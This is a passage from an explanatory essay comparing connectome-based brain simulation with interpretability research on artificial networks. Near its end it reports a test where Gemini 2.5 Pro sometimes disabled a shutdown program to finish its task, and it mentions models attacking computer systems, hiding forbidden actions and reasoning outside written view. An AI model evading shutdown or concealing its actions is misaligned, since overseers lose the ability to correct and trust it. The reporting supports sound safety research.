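Modellers have since used the atlas to check their simulations. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and made a map to compare with the measured one. Their simulated circuit favoured forward movement even without a stimulus.

### From one fly connectome to several

In 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the first connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses from a single female (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). An earlier map of a fly larva contained only 3,016 neurons (UKRI, *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*).

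A larger map followed in September 2026, after a 2025 preprint by Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. It covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and includes 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. The two parts are still joined through the neck, so researchers can follow a route from the eyes to the legs. The map took 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. At that rate, a mouse brain would take about 18,500 years, and mouse neurons are larger and have more complicated shapes.

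A second connectome helps researchers separate the wiring flies share from the peculiarities of one animal. Just under 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain exist only in males or have a different form in females, but 12 per cent have different connections. The differences are concentrated in areas associated with decisions and the control of behaviour. Comparing maps used to require sorting neurons into types by hand. In *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026) instead matched neurons by their pattern of connections alone and used two male nerve cords to assign types to about 13,000 neurons in a female one.

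### Simulating a fly from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much of a fly's behaviour they could predict by treating all its neurons as identical. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map. Each one is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, whose voltage *v* drifts back to a resting level of −52 millivolts unless input *g* pushes it away:

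d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) ÷ 20 ms

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* ÷ 5 ms

If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and resets. Each spike from an upstream neuron raises *g* by 0.275 millivolts per synapse between the two cells if a program has classified the upstream neuron as excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if inhibitory. Because *g* decays faster than *v* can respond, *v* rises by at most about 16 per cent of the jump in *g*. A single spike must therefore arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, although several weaker inputs in quick succession can add up.

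The strength per synapse, 0.275 millivolts, was the only number the researchers could adjust. The rest came from the connectome, the program's classifications and earlier experiments on flies. When the researchers made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron fired in one run out of 100, so the result depended on the wiring.

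The team then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model had predicted that 11 types would extend it, and ten did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of them also extended it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 92, because only 14 types had an effect. The model's success in identifying ten of those 14 is more informative than its overall accuracy. Across all experiments, 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test were right, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

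Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar, and experiments in living flies confirmed both predictions. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna have 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell in the grooming circuit, yet the model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it. Calcium imaging confirmed this. In the simulation, the other group also excites three neurons that inhibit the cell, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

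Some of the model's errors probably come from what it leaves out. A cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it had no effect in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Simulated neurons never fire without input, so Phantom had nothing to silence. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, whose effect seems to depend on neuropeptides.

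Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to fill in what the wiring diagram leaves out. They pieced together a connectome of the pathways that detect motion and built a network from it with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that cells of the same type are alike, which reduced the unknown quantities to 734, mostly the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. They then trained the network to estimate motion in video clips, using the usual methods for artificial networks and no recordings from flies.

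The team trained 50 versions and compared the best ones with 26 published studies of real neurons. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction across the versions was right for all 32 types of neuron whose preference was already known. The networks also developed detectors for moving edges in T4 and T5, the same two groups of cells that detect them in flies. Networks with the same wiring but random values for the unknown quantities still predicted the brightness preferences well but did badly on motion, which suggests that recovering some of the function from the wiring also requires knowing what the circuit is for.

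### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

Both fly teams had to check their predictions against recordings from other flies. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, recorded activity and mapped wiring in the same mouse. Researchers first filmed neurons in the living animal's visual cortex with calcium imaging. They then sliced and imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue and matched the cells in the two sets of images. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the block contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a paper on artificial networks inspired by the cortex, reports nearly 12,000 matched excitatory neurons.

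For those cells, researchers can check whether neurons joined by a connection that looks important in the images also have related activity. They cannot yet treat the block as a complete circuit, because it is only 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, many fibres enter from outside it, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The recordings also have the usual limits of calcium imaging.

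Some modellers have already used the data to build artificial networks whose starting weights and layout follow the measured wiring. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than networks without such constraints. This suggests that the cortex's layout is useful for such tasks, but the artificial networks could be solving them differently from the mouse. Other researchers have used recordings from mouse visual cortex to train networks that predict its activity, which does not require the wiring.

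### Why one wiring diagram fits many kinds of activity

A connectome gives the number and size of synapses, which are only a rough guide to their strength. Whether a synapse excites or inhibits can also be uncertain. Randi and colleagues describe a worm neuron that has the machinery to inhibit its partner with one chemical but excites it overall because it also releases a neuropeptide. Two neurons of the same shape can have different ion channels, so they can respond differently to the same input. Hormones and other modulators can change all of this from one hour to the next.

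In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder modeled a small circuit that drives rhythmic stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced rhythms that were almost impossible to tell apart. A researcher who had the circuit's wiring and a recording of its rhythm would therefore not know which combination a given animal had.

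This result is partly encouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a brain, because many combinations of settings might work. But the settings have to work together, so someone who measured each strength in a different animal and combined the averages could get a circuit that does not produce the rhythm at all. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, likewise concluded that realistic models of spiking networks remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connections.

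Lappalainen and colleagues had the same problem with their 50 networks, which shared one connectome and one training task. In some, a type of neuron called T4c responded to upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it responded to downward motion, and in a third group it had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group did only slightly better than the others. The upward and downward groups also used different mechanisms. In the downward group, two types of neuron that inhibit T4c had swapped roles, so the type that should respond to brightening responded to dimming, and vice versa.

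A few recordings can rule out many of these alternatives. When the researchers kept only the networks in which T4c preferred upward motion, the two inhibitory types also had the correct preferences, so recording T4c alone would have been enough to work out the other two.

*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a general theory of when this works. The preprint, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, describes the use of two artificial networks. A "teacher" stands in for a brain, and a "student" has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties. The researchers train the student to reproduce the teacher's activity, then check whether the two networks behave alike. The connections alone are often not enough to guarantee that they do. However, according to the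 abstract of a 2024 talk at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar, recordings from a small subset of neurons can make the student agree with the teacher, and the theory can identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

Activity is easier to predict from a wiring diagram when the wiring is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of their units from the task and which units were connected. When only 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.85 with the true activity. At 80 per cent, it was 0.38. When the researchers also supplied noisy estimates of each connection's strength, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. Brains are sparsely connected, so these results are encouraging. They also suggest that even rough measurements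 of synaptic strength would help a great deal.

In each of these tests, the student has the advantage of following the same kind of equations as the system it imitates. A model of a brain may not have that advantage. Randi and colleagues adjusted every connection in their model to fit recordings from nearly every neuron in the worm's head, but the model still did poorly, at least partly because it had no way to represent neuropeptides. Recordings can help find the right values for the quantities in a model, but not make up for a mechanism it leaves out.

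### Brain emulation so far

Some researchers want to go beyond predicting the activity of circuits and run a whole brain on a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish two versions of this goal. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or lack it.

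The most widely reported attempt of 2026 came in March, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, showed a simulated fly that walked around and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a leaky integrate-and-fire model with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, linked to a body in a physics simulator. The article's summary gives the simulation's accuracy as "91% behavior accuracy". In Shiu and colleagues' earlier study, 91% of the tested predictions were correct, so the figure probably comes from that study and does not measure how well the simulated fly behaves.

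The demonstration does show that a model based on a real connectome can produce recognisable behaviour when connected to a body, but it is harder to say how much of that behaviour comes from the wiring. The circuits that coordinate a fly's legs are in its nerve cord, which the FlyWire brain map does not include, so other software must have turned the brain's output into steps. The simulated fly also cannot form memories, because its synapses never change. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts how hobbyists put versions of the fly's nervous system into Minecraft, Doom and other games after the male connectome came out. Pinheiro is clear that this is not mind uploading.

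For the human brain, there are only plans and partial models. Researchers have simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, but they used simplified cells and had no human connectome to copy, so the simulations mainly test whether computers can handle the load. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole, and people have fully proofread 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons. In November 2026 Stanford announced an initiative to build a digital twin of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train it, and there are doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

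Large projects of this kind have disappointed before. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with about €1 billion over a decade. Schons, who led the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (Zanichelli and colleagues), writes on its website that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data but that several of its original goals proved harder than expected. He thinks the situation has changed, because in 2005 nobody had a computational model of even a worm, and researchers now have whole insect connectomes and several prototype models.

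### The case for expecting emulation to succeed

Many researchers in the field are confident that brain emulation will eventually succeed. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes emulation of a human brain as a question of "when, not if", though probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues think animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, bees and small fish, could be faithfully emulated within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less.

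They are optimistic partly because the physical limits on live recording do not apply to dead tissue, which a laboratory can image for as long as it has funding. Mapping a mouse or human brain is therefore mainly a problem of cost and scale, and costs have fallen a lot. Computing power is not the main obstacle either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would need about 100 trillion operations per second, which a single modern chip can perform. The simulation would also need one to two terabytes of memory, several times more than such a chip has, so it would have to run on several chips with fast connections between them.

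The main obstacle is the lack of data on how neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting a connectome, molecular labels, recordings and responses to stimulation from the same worm, fish or fly, then using them to learn rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its appearance and proteins. Researchers would then apply those rules to a mouse or human connectome, where they cannot record every cell. The results from flies give some reason to think this could work, since even crude rules about the strength and sign of connections produced many correct predictions.

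The plan depends on the rules carrying over from small brains to large ones, and nobody knows whether they will. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not know which biological details an emulation needs. Candidates include neuropeptides, gap junctions and glia, the non-neuronal cells that support and influence neurons. When they rated existing models on ten aspects, none did well on all ten, and some aspects were missing from every model. A fly emulation that learned from experience and responded correctly to interventions it had not been fitted to would be much stronger evidence than one that only walks.

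If an emulation did succeed, neuroscientists would have the same access to it as Olah has to an artificial network, and the same problem of working out which of the recorded numbers explain what the system does.

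## Breaking artificial networks into understandable parts

Researchers who study artificial networks have had this problem from the start, because they can read every number in the network. Most have approached it by looking for parts that each do something a person can describe in a few words. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but early studies found that many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher cannot tell from such a neuron's activation alone which of these things the network has detected.

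### Three features in two dimensions

For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in Korean, and on this hypothesis the network represents each one as a direction in the space of its activations. The activations of two neurons form a flat plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. But three features, A, B and C, can fit if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

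A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the two activations are 1 and 0. The next layer can check for each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's coordinates and adding the results:

A: (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1

B: (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5

C: (1 × −0.5) + (0 × −0.87) = −0.5

ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. That leaves 1, 0, 0, which is exactly right.

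The overlap causes trouble when features occur together. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After ReLU, the next layer still detects the right two features, but at half their strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and it detects nothing.

Superposition therefore works best for rare features. Suppose each of the three is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When any of them is present, it is alone 99 per cent of the time, and the next layer can recover it exactly. If each is present half the time, two or more overlap on half of all inputs. Many properties of text are rare, and real networks also have more room than the triangle. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so any two features need interfere only slightly.

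Researchers have observed superposition in small networks trained on artificial data with hand-chosen features. The networks arranged these features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. These experiments don't show how much large language models rely on superposition.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition either. Suppose two neurons hold only two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the next layer can read both features without interference, but the first neuron responds equally to both. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The other two involve features that the network represents nonlinearly and representations that combine parts without having separate features.

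### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong parts, researchers need a way to find the features mixed up in them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features from a large set. It works in two steps:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *c*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *d*

Here *x* is the list of activations from the original network. The encoder, a table of weights *E* with a constant *c* for each feature, turns *x* into *f*, a longer list that gives the strength of every feature. The decoder *D* contains one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, adds them all up with another set of constants, *d*, and so produces *x̂*, a reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

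loss = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)² + λΣ*fⱼ*

The first term is the error in the reconstruction. The second is the total strength of the active features multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. Raising λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features but reconstruct the activations less accurately. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could make the second term tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match. Some newer versions omit the second term and keep only the strongest few features. Once training ends, people or language models label each feature after reading the texts that activate it most.

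In the triangle example, the penalty can distort the result. If A is present alone with a strength of 1 and λ is 0.2, the autoencoder can reconstruct the activations perfectly by assigning A a strength of 1, for a loss of 0.2. But a strength of 0.9 gives a slightly lower loss, 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so the autoencoder learns to underestimate A's strength.

It can also merge features. When A and B occur together, an autoencoder with directions for A, B and C needs a total strength of 2 to reconstruct the activations. With a fourth direction, pointing at (0.5, 0.87), it would need a strength of only 1. So if A stands for Korean and B for recipes, and the two often occur together, training may produce a single feature for Korean recipes even though the original network represents the two properties separately.

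As with the inverse problem in MEG, researchers need an extra assumption to choose between answers that fit equally well. For an autoencoder, they assume that a good description uses few features. The features it finds also depend on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers from which training started. In a set of 131,000 features, only about 30 per cent were shared between runs. Autoencoders that keep only the strongest few features differed more than those with the penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers should not treat them as a complete list of what the model uses. Even untrained networks can produce plausible features, so a convincing label is weak evidence on its own.

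The reconstructions also leave a lot out. Researchers can measure how much by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's version and seeing how much worse it predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The damage had looked small in papers because they reported the change in loss (prediction error) on an ordinary scale, where a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 looks the same as a fall from 5.0 to 4.5 but takes far more training. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though converting loss into computing power is difficult.

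Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then tested whether they were useful for other tasks. The researchers had expected a detector built from a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for making models forget things. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they stopped prioritizing this research because it did not seem useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting in.

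Nanda and his team still recommend the method when researchers do not know what they are looking for. Researchers have used autoencoders to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing, and to help extract a goal that others had hidden in a model. But if researchers already have a concept in mind, Nanda's team thinks they will usually do better to collect examples of it and study those directly. Anthropic's team has also kept using the method, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called it a valuable tool in June's *Circuits Updates*.

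### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a way to trace this for a single prompt, using a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. While an autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, a transcoder learns to predict a block of neurons' output from its input, again through a small number of active features, and so imitates a step of the computation.

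To make an attribution graph, researchers first build a replacement model by swapping every block of neurons for transcoder features. Its predictions are imperfect, so for the prompt they want to study, they add back the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's version as an error term. They also fix the attention steps at their values from the original run. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that one prompt.

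With the attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the tokens, the earlier features and the error terms. Suppose a feature for "say Austin" has an input of 10, and an earlier feature for Texas has a strength of 4 and is connected to it with a weight of 1.25. The Texas feature then contributes 4 × 1.25 = 5, or half the total. The researchers calculate each contribution and draw it as an arrow in the graph.

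The full graph is too large to read, so a program calculates how much each item contributes to the output, directly or through other items, and prunes those that contribute least. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones. The error terms stay in the graph, and a large arrow from one of them means that the transcoders did not capture part of the explanation.

The graph describes only the replacement model, which might reach the same output by a different route, so the researchers check it by changing the corresponding activity in the original network. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, includes the question Amodei describes about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce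 "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with California activity from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a weaker path straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have combined two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

The swap is good evidence for the Texas step, because someone who thought the model had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would not have predicted the result. It does not confirm all the other arrows. Anthropic's researchers also chose their case studies from prompts on which the method worked, and they reported that it did not give them a satisfying explanation for most of the prompts they tried.

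Fixing the attention also means that the graph cannot show why the model moved information from one token to another. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes an attempt to explain this in GPT-2, a small, old language model. In attention, the model calculates a "query" vector for the current token and a "key" vector for each earlier token, then multiplies them together to score how relevant the earlier token is. The project trains separate transcoders for queries and keys, each with roughly 10 to 20 features active per token, so that a researcher can trace a score to particular pairs of features.

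Another option is to train networks that are easier to take apart. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained models to have fewer connections. For simple behaviours, they found small, understandable circuits that could produce the behaviour on their own. OpenAI calls this approach a very ambitious bet, and it does not help explain the ordinary models already in use.

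### Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers who use autoencoders and transcoders study a substitute for the network. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, argued that this substitution is mostly unnecessary. His 26,000-word essay carries weight partly because he helped produce the evidence he now rejects. In 2019 he and Olah found the circuit in InceptionV1 that introduced many researchers to the idea of superposition. A feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, and the two researchers concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to read.

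Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. He has also changed his mind about the neuron for cats and cars. He thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026).

Cammarata's experiments on vision networks are the strongest part of the case. When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. He found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the smallest networks should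 have had the most of it. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories, such as cars in general, which larger networks divided into particular kinds of car.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing during training and then comes to detect related things too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. The training history explains why they share a neuron, whereas in superposition the grouping is largely arbitrary.

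For language models, Cammarata gives numbers for "neuron poles". Many current models use a type of neuron that combines two weighted sums of its inputs, *g* and *u*:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. If *g* is 2, SiLU(*g*) is about 1.76. Multiplying this by a *u* of 1.5 gives an activation of about 2.6, and multiplying it by a *u* of −1.5 gives about −2.6. Because a neuron can respond to one thing with a large positive number and to another with a large negative one, Cammarata counts the two ends, or poles, separately. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

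These figures are remarkable because in 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. But the two studies used different tools, models and criteria, so the difference does not measure progress in any one of these. Cammarata also warns that the new figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples where he considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures.

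The vagueness of "one job" is a serious weakness, because a broad enough description can make almost any collection look coherent. "A V shape" covers both cats and cars, but a later layer still has to tell them apart. A better test is whether someone can use a neuron's description to predict what it will do.

### Testing the descriptions

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire ran such tests in a companion study in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that divides its neurons into groups called experts. The 90 per cent estimate came from a different model.

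They began by testing how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts that the model had selected, which raised the model's loss on text by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2, for instance, it would have risen to 2.058, and the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token would have dropped from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. Bushnaq's warning applies to this small increase too, since a good model may need a lot of extra training to reduce its loss by that much.

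To work out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. They then grouped the times it fired by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron represents Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

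AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, with 95 per cent accuracy when the alternatives were random texts. This is a fairly easy test, because random texts rarely have anything to do with the neuron's subject. A description as broad as "American places" might pass it for the Colorado neuron. Using passages about Utah as the alternatives would make the test harder.

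An accurate judge can also raise many false alarms when a neuron seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires in ten passages out of 10,000, and the judge is right about 95 per cent of the passages where the neuron fires and 95 per cent of those where it doesn't. The judge would find nine or ten of the real cases but also raise about 500 false alarms.

The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied the activations that the judge had predicted for each token from the description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. For example, if silencing a neuron raised the loss by ten units and at most eight were recoverable, the simulated activations would recover about 5.8. Agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more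 strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests that the descriptions capture something about what drives the neurons.

All these results are better for strong activations than for weak ones. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so the best-described activations also matter most. But removing the weak activations still raised the loss, so they have some effect.

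### Objections to the Goodfire results

An outside group that posts as inneratom-ai checked the work and noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted that expert's neurons too, and the share of neurons kept rose from the original study's 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. The group lowered this to 12 per cent by ranking all the active neurons together.

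It then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Within each family of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
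| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers are consistent with the claim that individual neurons are readable, but they imply that explaining a single token in a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of them. The prospect of such long explanations led Lillicrap and Kording to doubt that anyone could compress what a network has learned. The group has not yet tested the 90 per cent estimate itself.

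The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents the Goodfire researchers used and suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and invented patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in such unusual situations, which are where people concerned with safety most need to explain how models behave.

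Several prominent researchers were unimpressed by the essay. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. The companion study, which appeared after Potts responded, provides tests where the essay offered estimates. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reported that he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

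Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because they are percentages of different things. Cammarata estimates the share of neuron poles that have one main job. Hilton is talking about the workings of the whole model, including how those neurons combine, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

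Cammarata acknowledges that the main open question is how much the combinations matter. In the earlier example of two features at right angles, "responds to both features" accurately describes the first neuron. But a later layer can separate the features only by comparing the two neurons, so someone who studied the neurons one at a time would miss what the network represents. Cammarata has also said that some people have taken his claims too far and that he is not offering a full solution.

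Goodfire sells products for language models and for the life sciences, and it stands to benefit if customers believe that AI models are easier to understand than experts thought. Everyone who wrote the companion study works there. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't justify dismissing the results. Other groups can run these tests because Goodfire used an open model.

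### Why two leading teams changed their aims

Cammarata's optimism is unusual partly because two of the largest interpretability teams have been moving away from complete reverse engineering. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced its change in December 2025. Its researchers wrote that their field had produced useful applications from very incomplete understanding, and that explaining nearly everything in a network still seemed far out of reach. Nanda said in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, "This idea that we could fully understand the model hasn't really panned out."

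The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was a large part of the reason. Researchers had kept improving the trade-off between accurate reconstructions and few active features, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be to be useful. After six months of this work, they still did not know whether autoencoders could provide the understanding they wanted. Nanda and colleagues now advise choosing a task with a measurable result, such as discovering a goal that someone has hidden in a model, and trying the simplest methods first.

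They give the example of a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been warned that it would soon be shut down. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown program so that it could finish. Without looking inside the network, the researchers found from its written reasoning that it was confused by two instructions it could not both follow, although it had looked as if it was protecting itself. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

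A reader objected in the comments that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work by predicting its practical effects, and that researchers who judge projects this way will miss the most important discoveries. The team partly agrees. Its members disagree about how much basic research to do, and say they cannot rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with enough time. But they think that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, and that AI is advancing too quickly to wait for it.

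Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of detail. One result is the Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

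Lindsey first gives reasons why the work is urgent. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. Models' written reasoning may also become a less reliable record of their thinking, because newer models can do more of it without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. In the Gemini case, the simplest method was to read what the model wrote. That would not work on a model that left out the important steps, and researchers would have to look for those steps in its activations.

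## Reading and changing internal activity in brains and networks

Looking for a particular step in a model's activations is a form of decoding, which neuroscientists have used on brains for decades. Researchers in both fields also change internal activity and observe the effect on behaviour. Decoding can show that a system contains certain information, but finding out whether the system uses it usually requires such an intervention, and explaining the mechanism requires further work.

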